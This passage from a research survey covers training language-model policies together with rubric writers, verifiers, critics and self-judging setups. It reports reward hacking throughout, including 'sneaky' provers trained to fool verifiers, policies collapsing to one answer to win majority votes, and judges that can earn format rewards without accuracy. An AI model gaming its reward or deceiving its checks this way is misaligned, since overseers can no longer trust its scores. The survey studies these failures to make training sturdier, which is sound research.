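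The grader stayed frozen throughout. If it accepts a false claim as evidence that a criterion is met, new criteria may not stop the policy from exploiting that weakness. A more accurate grader isn't enough either. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes policies that scored better on their rubrics, even with a strong grader, but worse when language models compared whole answers without a rubric. The best of these policies won only 37.6% of such comparisons against its starting model. The rubrics omitted faults such as irrelevance and wordiness. Rewriting the rubric can address such omissions if the writer notices them.

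### Replacing only the saturated criteria

DynamicRubric writes a new rubric for every group of answers. In *RARE*, Tian, Xu and colleagues (2026) change much less of the rubric. They trained a 4-billion-parameter policy to write video scripts, starting with a fixed rubric for each prompt. Whenever all eight scripts got full marks on a criterion, GPT-5.4 could replace that criterion with one aimed at a remaining difference between the scripts. It replaced at most three criteria at a time and kept the rest.

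In one case, all eight ghost stories contained the elements the prompt required. The replacement criterion tested whether the ending explained the earlier clues. One script got no marks because it revealed the ghost to be a fear of failure, which left the supernatural events unexplained.

Policies trained this way scored 75.8 on a 100-point scale, compared with 72.0 for fixed rubrics. The best version wrote criteria that penalised a fault seen in the scripts. Policies trained with criteria that rewarded a desired quality scored only 74.0. Tian and colleagues also adapted two earlier methods that revise rubrics more freely, and both did slightly worse than the matching fixed rubrics. Changing the criteria therefore does not guarantee improvement, although researchers testing a new method may not get the best possible results from the methods they compare it with.

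GPT-5.4 both wrote the new criteria and scored the final scripts, so its biases could have inflated the gain. But computer science students also preferred *RARE* when they compared 60 pairs of scripts without knowing which method had produced each one. The majority favoured *RARE* in 38 pairs and fixed rubrics in 13.

Dropping a criterion could let the policy slip back into the old fault. Tian and colleagues checked for this by scoring new scripts on the replaced criteria. At the end of training, 90.4% of the scripts still got full marks on them. The replacements separated the scripts in 78.2% of cases when first introduced. About a quarter of the replacements that the researchers followed into the second pass through the data had saturated too.

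The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) notes that changing criteria make training scores harder to compare, as happens with any updated judge. In *DRACO*, policies trained with changing rubrics averaged 67% and 74% during training, compared with about 95% for those trained with fixed rubrics. The changing rubrics were harder by design. Answers from the full method averaged 91.3% when the researchers rescored them on the fixed rubrics. The survey suggests keeping stable criteria for qualities such as factuality and safety, and changing only the detailed ones.

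### Training the writer and the grader in turn

*Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes Rubric-ARM, a method that trains both parts of the judge, a rubric writer and a grader. The writer produces a rubric from the prompt alone, and the grader uses it to choose between two answers. Both parts receive a reward when the grader chooses the answer already known to be preferred, so the writer gets no reward for a rubric that separates the answers but favors the wrong one.

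Each round trains the judge while the writer is frozen, then trains the writer while the judge is frozen. After three rounds, the judge averaged 74.8% on ten benchmarks, compared with 72.4% when the writer was trained first. Most of that gap comes from one test of precise instruction-following, where accuracy was 41.9% compared with 24.4%. On the other nine benchmarks, the average gap is 0.8 points.

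Xu and colleagues attribute the benefit of training the grader before the rubric writer to the noise in each update. With a fixed rubric, the grader's update is noisy only because its choice is sometimes right and sometimes wrong. This noise is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the grader's chance of being right. The writer's update has the same kind of noise, plus more because some rubrics make a correct choice more likely than others. Training the grader first reduces the noise they share, since p(1 − p) falls from 0.24 at 60% accuracy to 0.09 at 90%. The proof assumes that the writer's gradients aren't much smaller than the grader's. It doesn't show that taking turns is better than updating both parts at once, and the experiments compare only the two orders.

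Rubric-ARM uses fixed preference labels and freezes the judge before the policy trains against it, so unlike DynamicRubric, it doesn't adapt its criteria to the policy's current answers. A 7-billion-parameter policy trained with it still averaged 55.4% on tests of instruction-following and general responses, up from 46.8% before training. A policy trained with another reasoning judge averaged 52.3%. In a separate experiment with DPO, the policy's average kept rising over three rounds of new answers labelled by the same frozen judge.

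## Judges trained to find the policy's faults

DynamicRubric rewards its rubric writer for separating the policy's answers, but not for those answers being bad. Other schemes reward the judge for exposing weaknesses in the policy's current answers, and reward the policy when the judge fails to do so. Such a judge can uncover faults that nobody thought to list, but because each model's gain is the other's loss, there is more theoretical reason to expect the two models to chase each other than in the schemes described so far.

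### Prover–verifier games

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a large model, the prover, to solve grade-school mathematics problems while a much smaller verifier scored its solutions. A prompt assigned the prover either a helpful or a "sneaky" role. Both roles earned reward for solutions that the verifier scored highly, but the solutions had to be correct in the helpful role and wrong in the sneaky one. The verifier learned from the known answers to score correct solutions above wrong ones. Here the policy searches for the judge's faults instead of the judge searching for the policy's, but their aims conflict in the same way.

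In each round, the verifier trained first, and the prover then trained against it. Both restarted from their original weights every time, and only the verifier's training data changed. That data mixed solutions from the initial prover and the provers of all earlier rounds, so the verifier kept seeing the tricks earlier provers had used.

The verifiers became harder to fool. To test them, the researchers trained separate sneaky provers with three different rewards. After the initial round, a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's pretraining compute resisted all three attacks for 8,000 steps. One with a thousandth remained vulnerable to two of them until round 4. When the verifier had a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and produced weak provers. A verifier as large as the prover did not become harder to fool over the rounds, perhaps because a prover similar to the verifier can more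 easily predict the verifier's mistakes.

The researchers also gave contractors 45 seconds to decide whether a solution was correct. Training the prover on correctness alone eventually made its solutions largely unintelligible, and the contractors' accuracy fell. When the researchers trained the prover with the verifier, the contractors' accuracy on helpful solutions rose over the rounds and eventually matched their accuracy on the original model's solutions. The contractors became worse at spotting the sneaky prover's mistakes, though the researchers warn that this part of the study may be flawed.

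According to Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, the readable prover solved about 60% of the problems, compared with 80% for one trained on correctness alone. They avoided this loss of accuracy by training one model to solve problems, freezing it, and training a second to rewrite its solutions in a form that a verifier could check. Together, the two models solved 56.9% of their test problems, compared with 57.0% for the solver alone and 22.3% for their version of the original game. They did not test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check.

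### Telling the policy's answers from reference answers

A judge can also work like the detector in a generative adversarial network, learning to score reference answers above the policy's while the policy tries to close the gap. In *Adversarial Preference Optimization* (2023), GPT-4 wrote the reference answers. The policy maximises, and the judge minimises,

(average score of the policy's answers) − (average score of the reference answers).

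Nobody has to compare the answers, because an answer's label depends only on where it came from. But if the policy writes a better answer than GPT-4 did, the judge still learns to score it lower. The judge can also label answers correctly by recognising GPT-4's style instead of assessing quality.

The researchers therefore required the judge's preferences to stay close to people's, as measured by KL divergence. The only part of this divergence that depends on the judge is the usual preference loss, so the judge trains on

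loss = L(reference over policy's answer) + β₂ × L(human-preferred over rejected answer),

where L is the Bradley–Terry loss and β₂ is the weight of the human preferences. Without the second term, the judge agreed with held-out human preferences only 56.6% of the time after one round, and it was too inaccurate to train a policy. A judge trained on human preferences alone agreed 63.0% of the time. With both terms, agreement was 66.7% after the first round, 67.1% after the second and 67.6% after the third. Most of the gain came in the first round, when the judge had seen only the initial policy's answers. GPT-4's answers therefore probably helped more than adapting to the changing policy did.

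These judges restarted from the same base model every round. A judge that kept its weights from one round to the next led to the best policy in the second round but did not improve the policy in the third. By then its predicted probabilities differed from people's choices by 9.3 percentage points on average, compared with 3.1 for the restarted judge.

Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, trained one network as both policy and judge, and it reasoned before giving each answer or verdict. They found that a judge shown one answer at a time gave the policy very noisy rewards. As the policy approaches the quality of the reference answers, such a judge can only guess which kind of answer it has. In their final method, the judge sees a reference answer and a policy answer to the same question, and either picks one or calls a tie. For mathematics, the rewards were:

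- judge: 1 for picking the reference answer, 0.55 for a tie and 0 for picking the policy's answer
- policy: 1 if the judge picks its answer, 0.6 for a tie and 0 if the judge picks the reference answer

If the judge has a probability p of picking the reference answer, its average reward for choosing an answer is p. Calling a tie gives a higher average reward only if p is below 0.55, for example when the policy's answer is the same as the reference. After about 150 steps, the judge called a tie in around 70% of comparisons.

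On a set of general mathematics problems, a 7-billion-parameter policy reached 57.5%. The best other method without an answer checker reached 49.3%, and training with a checker reached 66.2%. The researchers also trained policies to write poems, using human poems as references. GPT-5 preferred the 7-billion-parameter policy's poem to the human one 25.0% of the time, compared with 5.9% for a model trained to imitate the human poems.

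The experiments also showed clear signs of chasing. When a 1.5-billion-parameter judge was trained only on current answers to mathematics problems, its reward began to swing widely after about 300 steps. Cai and colleagues report that the policy cycled through a fixed set of tricks, reusing old ones after the judge had forgotten them. Eventually the judge rated everything a tie, and the policy stopped improving. Its accuracy was 35.4%, compared with 41.3% for the full method.

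The full method prevents this with a replay buffer, a store of all past answers that supplies half of the judge's comparisons. In the two-equation model from earlier, if past swings average out, the buffer halves the judge's reaction to current answers and doubles the judge step size at which cycles start to grow. Comparing answers in pairs and allowing ties also helped. Accuracy fell to 36.9% when the judge was given answers one at a time and to 38.6% when it couldn't declare a tie.

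In the 7-billion-parameter poetry run, both models' rewards oscillated despite replay, and so did the score on validation prompts. That score still rose overall, so the models were not just chasing each other. Cai and colleagues suggest that some swings may reflect ambiguity, since several styles of poem can be equally good.

### Naming one fault for an outside check

In *RLAC* (2025), the judge is a critic that reads an answer and picks out one likely fault, such as a false claim in a biography or a test case that a program would fail. An outside validator then checks whether the fault is real. If it is, the critic gets a reward of 1 and the policy gets 0. Otherwise the rewards are reversed, so the critic gains nothing by inventing faults.

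The reasoning behind this design starts from an answer that must meet every criterion. Let R be 1 if the answer meets a criterion and 0 if it doesn't. The answer is fully correct only if the lowest R is 1, so checking the worst criterion is enough. The critic learns to find that criterion, and training solves

max over policies, min over critics: average R(prompt, answer, the critic's criterion).

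A perfect critic would make one check as informative as checking everything. A weaker critic lets some faulty answers earn full reward.

The researchers tested the method on biographies, using FactScore, which checks claims against Wikipedia. After an 8-billion-parameter policy was trained with the critic, 88.9% of the claims in its eight-sentence biographies were correct, up from 65.3%. A method that checked every claim reached 86.7% and needed 5.7 times as many checks. FactScore also served as the validator during training, so the test could miss false claims that FactScore accepts.

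At first, many of the critic's complaints were trivial or wrong, and the share of correct claims fell to 64.1% before it rose. Training a critic to find faults is of little use if the checks on its claims are unreliable. When the researchers replaced the validator's verdicts with random ones in a test with a 4-billion-parameter policy, the policy ended slightly worse than before training.

They also compared a trained critic with a frozen one. Both produced biographies with about 82% correct claims, but the policy with the frozen critic got there partly by making fewer claims. By the end, about 81% of the claims the frozen critic flagged were correct, so it did little better than picking claims at random. About 60% of the claims the trained critic flagged were correct, so it found false claims roughly twice as often as random picking would.

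Results for code were similar. Over three rounds, the share of the frozen critic's test cases that exposed a real bug fell from 42.3% to 33.9%, while the trained critic's stayed above 39%. The policy trained with the frozen critic then solved 92.1% of the problems in HumanEval, a standard coding test, and the policy trained with the updated critic solved 93.3%. The two scores differ by only two problems out of 164, so the evidence that updating the critic kept it useful is stronger than the evidence that it improved the policy.

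### Writing criteria that separate the answers

Ding, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *EvoRubrics*, trained a policy and a rubric writer together on medical questions. At every step, the policy writes four answers to a question and the writer, which sees only the question, produces four rubrics. A separate grader scores each answer with each rubric. The policy's reward for an answer is its average score, and the writer's reward for a rubric is the equally weighted sum of four terms:

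1. Discrimination is the standard deviation of the scores that the rubric gives the four answers.
2. Diversity is the average difference in meaning between the criteria.
3. Alignment is the grader's rating of how similar the rubric is to a human-made one.
4. Constructiveness is how much the answers' scores on the human-made rubric rise after the policy revises them using the new rubric.

The discrimination term, like DynamicRubric's separation reward, would be the same if the rubric ranked the answers backwards, so the correct order has to come from the human-made rubric.

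That did not always work. One rubric from training, about warning signs of dangerous throat swelling, gave −7 points to answers that listed specific medical signs and −6 to answers that clearly explained when to seek emergency care. The alignment term may miss such errors because it measures the similarity of whole rubrics. Averaging scores over four rubrics reduces the effect of any one faulty rubric.

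In a variant without human-made rubrics, Ding and colleagues dropped the alignment term and measured constructiveness with the new rubric itself. This favours criteria that answers fail at first but can easily meet once the policy sees the rubric. For example, a criterion requiring a one-line summary at the end could score well whether or not the summary helped the reader.

The table gives results for a 4-billion-parameter policy. The first two scores are the percentage of available points it earned on medical questions, and the FollowBench score is the percentage of instructions it followed completely.

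| Test | Before reinforcement learning | Fixed human-made rubrics | Full method | Without human-made rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Hard | 23.8 | 27.8 | 36.6 | 34.0 |
| RaR-Medicine | 45.7 | 42.2 | 60.5 | 41.7 |
| FollowBench | 38.8 | 32.5 | 53.9 | 34.5 |

The variant did nearly as well as the full method on HealthBench, which also supplied the training questions, but fell below its starting point on the other two tests. Training on fixed human-made rubrics also lowered scores on those two tests, so the decline may come from the narrow set of training questions rather than from removing the human-made rubrics.

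There is little evidence that the rubric writer learned what people prefer in general. On a separate set of 1,147 comparisons, a grader using the full method's rubrics chose the answer people preferred 51.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Without human-made rubrics during training, the figure was 51.0%.

Ding and colleagues report no oscillation, which the writer's lower learning rate, a quarter of the policy's, may have helped prevent. They warn that the two models could amplify shared biases because both are built on the same underlying network.

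### How often cycling has been measured

Among these six works, only Cai and colleagues' shows repeated swings. Kirchner and colleagues saw uneven progress with an alternative reward that put each role's aim of being correct or incorrect ahead of convincing the verifier. The number of steps the sneaky prover needed to fool each new verifier fell from round 1 to round 3, then rose from round 5, but a single dip is not enough to establish a cycle. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the helpful and sneaky solutions had developed distinct styles, which were easier for the verifier to learn than correctness.

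Joint training can also stall without cycling. In the fixed-schedule run by Chen and colleagues, the average score on five benchmarks rose only from 60.8 to 61.0 between steps 500 and 1,000, as advantage collapse worsened.

Several of the other experiments were too short to reveal a slow cycle. Kim and Lee show two rounds, *Adversarial Preference Optimization* covers three, and Ding and colleagues trained for one pass through the data and ran each experiment once. *RLAC* shows 16 rounds on biographies and reports no swings, but an outside check of every proposed fault may have prevented them. The main reasons to expect chasing to be common are therefore equations and experience with image generators.

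Unpublished failures probably make joint training look more stable than it is. Kirchner and colleagues chose how much old data to give the verifier partly by checking whether its robustness increased from round to round, which favored settings that gave steady progress. Cai and colleagues' mathematics runs were stable with the full method and swung severely only without the replay buffer. Other teams may have seen similar swings while choosing their settings and not reported them.

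Ablations can overstate instability. If researchers remove one component without retuning the rest, training may become less stable than it would be in a system designed without that component. The published runs show that chasing can happen in language-model training, but they are too small and selective a sample for estimating how often it does.

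## When no outside labels reach the judge

A model that scores its own answers needs no annotators or answer keys, but nothing in the training loop can expose an error it makes both when answering and when judging. Many papers describe their systems' rewards as self-generated, but most of these systems still use outside labels somewhere, and where they use them matters a good deal.

### Learning from a majority vote

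The simplest judge of this kind is a vote among the policy's own answers. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, had a 7-billion-parameter model write 32 solutions to each math problem. The most common final answer became the label. Solutions with that answer received a reward of 1, and the rest received 0. The votes come from the current policy, so every policy update also changes the judge.

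Suppose the policy is asked how a coat's price changes if it rises by 20% and then falls by 20%. The price ends 4% lower, but the policy answers "unchanged" in three of four attempts. The majority vote scores the answers 1, 1, 1 and 0. These scores have a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.433, so each wrong answer gets a group-relative advantage of +0.58 and the right one gets −1.73. An answer checker would have scored them 0, 0, 0 and 1, which would have reversed the sign of every advantage, giving −0.58 for each wrong answer and +1.73 for the right one.

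When the vote picks a wrong answer, the update makes that answer more common, so the next vote is more likely to be unanimous. Once all four answers agree, they all receive the maximum reward. Their advantages are then zero (advantage collapse), so the update no longer changes the wrong answer.

If three of the four answers had been right, the vote would have produced the same advantages as the checker. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves more generally that training on a majority vote drives the probability of the most likely answer towards 1, whether or not that answer is correct.

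### What happened in longer runs

Shafayat and colleagues trained policies on three sets of problems and tested them on three other sets with known answers. At its best, each policy was about twice as accurate as the starting model. On two of the training sets, training on the vote worked about as well as training on the true answers.

The third set, DAPO, was harder and had 17,398 problems. Test accuracy peaked after roughly 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while a policy trained on the true answers kept improving. At its peak, the self-trained policy reached only about 75% of the other policy's final accuracy. As accuracy collapsed, the training reward jumped, because the policy had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to every problem. Training on one of the easier sets led to a similar collapse after more than two passes through the data.

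In the coat example, the policy starts with a mistake and the vote reinforces it. On DAPO, training created a new mistake, because a policy that gives the same answer to every problem wins every vote. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes an extreme case of this in a 3-billion-parameter model trained on science problems. At step 846, the model correctly worked out that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave its final answer as 0. It did the same on a problem about a spinning wheel, and both answers earned full reward.

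*Co-rewarding* (2025) reports sharp declines with majority voting on three more models, all from the Qwen family. A method that also used rephrased versions of each question stayed stable. Rephrasing may help with mistakes that depend on the wording, but if a model gets the coat question wrong in any wording, its wrong answers would still outvote the right one.

Shafayat and colleagues also tried storing the starting model's majority answers and using them as labels throughout training. The policy did about as well, and training was much more stable. Because the stored labels differ from problem to problem, the policy can no longer get a high reward by giving the same answer to every problem.

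They tested two other remedies. Holding out 1% of DAPO with its true answers, about 170 problems, was enough to find a good stopping point. Training on only the easiest third of the problems prevented the collapse for three passes through the data, and brought the policy close to one trained with true answers on the whole set. They could pick out the easy problems without labels, by how strongly the votes agreed.

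### Models that grade answers in words

Voting works only with short answers that a program can compare. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) extended self-training to open-ended requests. One model writes several answers to a prompt, grades them according to written instructions, and then trains with DPO to prefer the answers it graded higher. The improved model starts the next round. If its judging lags behind its writing, progress levels off. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) therefore also had the model grade its own gradings, and trained it on the results.

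In *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models*, Shi, Huang and colleagues (2025) reran Meta-Rewarding on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The only outside labels were examples of good judging written by GPT-4o, which they used to train the model before the first round. On AlpacaEval 2, with GPT-4 as grader and a correction for length, the model's win rate rose from 23.1% to 34.2%, 36.4% and 37.5% over three rounds. More than three-quarters of the gain came in the first round. On Arena-Hard, the second and third rounds added almost nothing.

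In the same study, three rounds of DPO with a separate, frozen reward model reached 47.2% on AlpacaEval 2. Shi and colleagues were promoting a rival method and may not have found the best settings for Meta-Rewarding. Still, one would expect the plateau if the extra layer of grading misses the same errors as the layer below it.

Later systems reward the judge for properties that are easier to measure than accuracy. *Multi-Agent Evolve* (2025) uses a judge that scores questions and answers without reference answers. A critical part of the judge's training is a format reward, which is 1 if its output contains exactly one valid score, 0.5 if it contains more than one, and 0 otherwise. This reward doesn't depend on whether the score is accurate, so a judge could receive the full format reward by giving every answer a correctly formatted 9.

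*Self-Evolving Deep Research via Joint Generation and Evaluation* presents SCORE, a method in which one network both writes reports and evaluates them. As evaluator, the network is rewarded for choosing criteria under which several reports reach similar conclusions. Four reports on a disputed medical treatment could agree perfectly by all concluding that more research is needed. The researchers describe agreement as a sign of stability, not correctness, and their proof shows only that the reward measures how reproducible the reports are.

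SCORE does draw on outside information. The model can retrieve documents to check claims and citations, and a fixed controller limits which criteria it may choose and sets how it must verify evidence. These checks can expose an invented citation, but they help less when the retrieved documents are wrong or when the evaluator misreads them in the same way as the writer.

The SCORE researchers also analyse what happens when both roles update the same weights in turn. For small steps, the combined effect is roughly that of minimising a single loss,

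L(writer) + αL(evaluator) + λ × KL(policy ‖ reference),

where α is the evaluator's step size divided by the writer's and λ is the weight of the KL penalty. Speeding up the evaluator therefore gives agreement more weight. True quality appears nowhere in the formula, except so far as the evaluator's scores reflect it.

### Single models that still learn from outside labels

*URPO* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trains one network as both policy and judge on three kinds of data. One is mathematics and coding problems, where a program checks the network's answers. Another is sets of answers with a known ranking, which the network scores. Its reward for scoring them is Kendall's τ, the number of pairs it orders correctly minus the number it orders incorrectly, divided by the total number of pairs. With three answers and one pair in the wrong order, τ is (2 − 1)/3, or 0.33.

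For each open-ended prompt, the network writes eight answers and scores them itself, and these scores are the only reward. Training on these prompts begins after 100 steps on the other two kinds of data, which continue to be used alongside them.

Almost all of the network's skill as a judge came from outside labels. Without the ranked answers, it judged poorly, scoring 62.4 on RewardBench, a test of choosing the better of two answers, compared with 57.2 before training. With ranked answers and checked problems but no self-scored data, it scored 85.2. Lu and colleagues highlight this figure when they say that the network outdid a separately trained judge, which scored 83.6.

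Self-scoring seems mainly to have preserved an ability that the rest of the training would have weakened. The starting model's win rate on AlpacaEval was 41.6%. Training without the open-ended prompts lowered this to 31.4%, and including them raised it to 44.8%. Most of the 13.4-point gap between the two trained models is the 10.2-point loss that including the prompts prevented.

*SPARK* (Liu, Zang and colleagues, 2025) makes even more use of outside labels. It compares every answer with a reference answer and uses the result to reward the policy directly. It then reuses the same results to teach the network to mark an answer right or wrong, choose the better of two, and repair a wrong one. The network's own verdicts never reward the policy during training. The network uses them only after training, to decide whether to revise an answer.

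Self-judgment can be unreliable without training. When Liu and colleagues had an untrained 7-billion-parameter vision-language model review and revise its own answers, its average score on seven mathematics tests fell from 49.1% to 39.9%. After ordinary training on checked answers, the same procedure raised the average from 55.2% to 56.6%. The full SPARK model reached 58.8%.

In *Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation*, Batjargal and Tomuro (2026) tried a similar scheme on programming with a 3-billion-parameter model. The share of its programs that passed the training problems' tests rose from 59.3% in the first iteration to 69.6% in the sixth. Its score on HumanEval, which it hadn't trained on, fell from 79.6% before training to 77.4%. After five iterations, its KL divergence from the starting model was about 34 times that of a model trained only on test results.

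The drop on HumanEval is fewer than four problems in a single run, and most of the extra training was on repairing code rather than judging it. The drift is much clearer than the loss of skill. The drift also has a different cause from the majority-vote collapse, since every label came from running the programs. Sharing weights between two tasks can move a policy away from good behaviour even when the labels are sound.

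RLCER, the method in *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics*, comes closer to self-reward. The policy writes criteria for good reasoning, and a separate frozen model checks whether each solution meets them. In one experiment, the policy earned reward only for meeting its own criteria, not for correct answers, yet its accuracy on competition problems rose. Accuracy did not rise when random scores replaced the scores based on those criteria.

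The answer key is still used on every question, because a criterion counts only if its correlation with correct answers exceeds 0.2. The key is also used to train the part of the policy that writes the criteria, which is rewarded for the fraction that pass this test. During training, the surviving criteria became better predictors of correct answers and harder to meet. When the researchers removed this reward, the correlation stayed flat and the policy met its criteria more and more easily.

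### Assuming that the newer answer is better

Mutual-Taught, Shi and colleagues' method, keeps the judge separate from the policy. The policy first trains with DPO on answers that the judge has ranked. The updated policy and its predecessor then answer the same prompts, and the judge learns to score the newer answer higher, on the guess that it is better. The starting judge was a reward model already trained on preference data. The method adds no outside labels after that, but it trains each new judge from this original one, so the old labels keep some influence.

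Shi and colleagues present this as a form of expectation–maximisation, a standard method for fitting a model when part of the data is hidden, in this case the ideal distribution of answers. Updating the policy improves the estimate of that distribution, and updating the judge fits it to the new estimate. They prove that the judge's expected score for ideal answers never falls from one round to the next.

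The proof assumes that each step finds the exact optimum and that the guessed labels are right on average. The second assumption is the doubtful one. If the policy has just learned to pad its answers because the judge overrates padding, the newer answers contain more padding, and the judge learns to score padding even higher. The quantity in the proof also doesn't measure quality, since a judge could raise it by adding a point to every score.

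Two safeguards limit bad guesses. The judge picks the policy checkpoint that most often beats the previous policy, and training stops if the best one wins less than 60% of the time. The researchers also discard pairs in which the current judge strongly favours the older answer. Both safeguards rely on the judge, so they miss cases where it wrongly prefers the newer answer.

Over two rounds, the policy's win rate nevertheless rose from 23.1% to 38.4% and then 54.1% on AlpacaEval 2, and from 20.6% to 33.9% and then 38.4% on Arena-Hard. The judge's RewardBench score rose from 84.7 to 87.0, entirely because of gains on the reasoning questions. A different policy, from the Mistral family, reached a win rate of 46.8% when trained with the improved judge, compared with 42.0% when trained with the original one. GPT-4 graded all the policies in these comparisons.

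On tests with known answers, accuracy in grade-school mathematics fell from 75.2% to 70.7%, while scores for common sense and truthfulness rose. A policy trained with a frozen judge lost slightly more accuracy in mathematics, so updating the judge probably didn't cause the drop.

The assumption that the newer policy is better failed in a longer run. The policy's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 34.7% to 41.0% and then 44.9% over the first three rounds, but fell to 40.3% in the fourth. In that round, the judge still scored the new policy's answers above the old one's 57.7% of the time. The 60% threshold would have detected this failure, but not if the judge had wrongly favored the new answers slightly more often.

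### An agent that scores its own progress

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents*, use a model's written comments on its own work as a reward. In their method, Self-Guide, an agent shopping in a simulated store or moving objects around a simulated house writes a short assessment before each action. It labels its progress positive, neutral or negative, and the label and reasoning help it choose what to do next. During training, the labels are also worth +0.1, 0 and −0.1. The total reward for an attempt is

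R = (result of the task) + λ × (sum of the agent's own scores),

where a success typically counts as 1 and a failure as 0.

An attempt in the simulated store can take up to 15 steps. With λ at 1, an agent that called every step positive could earn 1.5 for a failed purchase, more than it would earn for a successful one with neutral labels. Wang and colleagues therefore set λ to zero for the first 40 of 100 training steps, so that the agent learns to write useful assessments before they affect its reward. They raise λ to 1 by training step 50, hold it there until step 70, and return it to zero by step 80, so only the task's result counts for the last 20 steps.

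The schedule mattered a lot. A 1.7-billion-parameter model reached a final success rate in the store of 56.3% with the full schedule, 53.2% without the late reduction, and 39.7% with λ at 1 from the start. An agent that wrote assessments but earned no reward for them reached 49.2%, so using the scores as reward too early was worse than never using them. Ordinary training without assessments gave 32.0%. Most of the improvement therefore came from having the agent stop and assess its progress, with a smaller amount from the self-made reward.

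### Which gains hold up on outside tests

The table shows the difference, in percentage points, between each system and the closest version in the same study that didn't use its self-made training signal. The column for outside tests covers questions with known answers or tasks that a program scores.

| System | Compared with | Outside tests | Graded by a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-Rewarding, 8B | DPO with a frozen judge | – | −9.7 |
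| Mutual-Taught, 8B | DPO with a frozen judge | +0.7 | +6.9 |
| URPO, 7B | A separately trained judge | +3.0 | +2.6 |
| SPARK, 7B | Checked answers alone | +4.8 | – |
| RLCER, 8B | Checked answers alone | +1.3 | – |
| Self-Guide, 7B, in the store | Assessments without reward | +3.9 | – |

The four systems with the clearest gains on outside tests all receive outside results throughout training, and even their gains are uncertain. More than two-thirds of SPARK's lead comes from two competitions with 30 and 40 problems, where it got seven more answers right. On a newer Qwen model, URPO did no better at mathematics than a policy with a separate judge. Mutual-Taught's advantage is mostly in GPT-4's grades, which a policy can learn to raise without giving better answers.

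Majority-vote training without any labels improved accuracy on outside tests. Some of that improvement may not come from the votes. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) points to earlier findings that models can improve under rewards unrelated to correctness, or appear to improve because they saw the test questions before. It proposes checking whether errors in the votes share a pattern across a batch. Unrelated errors would tend to cancel out in the update, while a shared error, such as answering 0 to every question, would add up.

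### What self-made labels can add

Training a model on its own majority votes can also help by making it give its most common answer more consistently. If it already gives the right answer 60% of the time, this training makes it give that answer nearly always. This is often called sharpening.

Suppose a model gives the right answer 60% of the time on seven of ten questions, and 20% of the time on the other three, where one wrong answer is more common. Its average accuracy is 48%. If training pushes the most common answer to 100% on every question, average accuracy rises to 70%, even though accuracy on the last three questions falls from 20% to zero.

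The starting model could have reached the same 70% by taking a majority vote over its answers to each question. Training saves the computation that vote requires, and some of the skill may carry over to new problems. When Shafayat and colleagues trained a model on test questions without their answers, its majority vote became only slightly more accurate than the starting model's.

Correcting the last three questions requires enough outside labels to outweigh the votes, much as in the two-equation model. In the coat example, if a checker replaces the vote in a share q of the updates, the right answer's average advantage is 1.73q − 1.73(1 − q), which is positive only when q is above one half. The calculation also assumes at least one right answer in the group. Once the policy always writes that the price is unchanged, the checker scores every answer 0 and every advantage is zero again, so someone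 has to show the model the right answer.

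## Choosing when each model is updated

Once developers have a source of labels, they have to decide how often to train the judge on them. Updating the judge at every step keeps it current with the policy's latest answers, but it also means the policy trains towards a target that keeps changing. With less frequent updates, the target stays fixed for longer, but the judge falls out of date as the policy's answers change. Published systems use schedules across nearly this whole range, though few of their papers report tests of more than one.

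### The schedules in use

Several systems from earlier sections update both models at every step or in a small fixed ratio. Others train the policy and the judge in long alternating phases. *EvoLM* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2026) trains one 8-billion-parameter network for 50 steps as the policy and then 50 steps as a rubric writer. *LegalEvolver* (2026), which trains an agent to predict court judgments, keeps its rubrics fixed during each policy phase so that the criteria stay consistent, then revises them using the updated policy's searches. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) retrains the judge on its old labels after every 100,000 policy samples.

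A few systems use a measurement to decide when to update a model. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, train a judge to tell human-written answers from the policy's. After 20 warm-up steps, they update the judge only when its accuracy on new answers falls below a threshold. There is good reason to pause its training while it is accurate, because a judge that recognised every policy answer would score them all near zero and leave the policy little to learn from.

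| System | When the models update | What the judge learns from |
|---|---|---|
| PRIME | Both on every batch, with the judge's learning rate twice the policy's | Answer checker |
| Hong and colleagues (Cooper) | The judge alongside the policy throughout | Checked answers and rewritten wrong ones |
| EvoRubrics | Both at every step, with the writer's learning rate a quarter of the policy's | Human-made rubrics |
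| *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, continuous version | One judge update, then two policy updates, per 64 comparisons | Simulated human choices |
| RL Tango | Three policy steps per judge step | Answer checker |
| Li and colleagues (EvoLM) | 50 policy steps, then 50 writer steps | Newer policy answers, assumed better than older ones |
| Ackermann and colleagues | One judge retraining per 100,000 policy samples | Old comparisons, reweighted |
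| Wolf and colleagues | 6,000 policy steps per round, for four rounds | A gold judge |
| Damani and colleagues | The judge only when its accuracy drops | Human-written answers |
| Chen and colleagues (RACE) | Phases of roughly 25 policy steps and 12 writer steps, ended by measurements | The previous rubric's ordering of answers |

How fast the judge changes relative to the policy depends on the size of each update as well as the update ratio. Ten small updates can change the judge about as much as one large one, so ratios are comparable only between systems with similar learning rates and batch sizes. Developers can also leave the schedule unchanged and vary how much the judge's score counts, as in Self-Guide.

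### A simulation with known true quality

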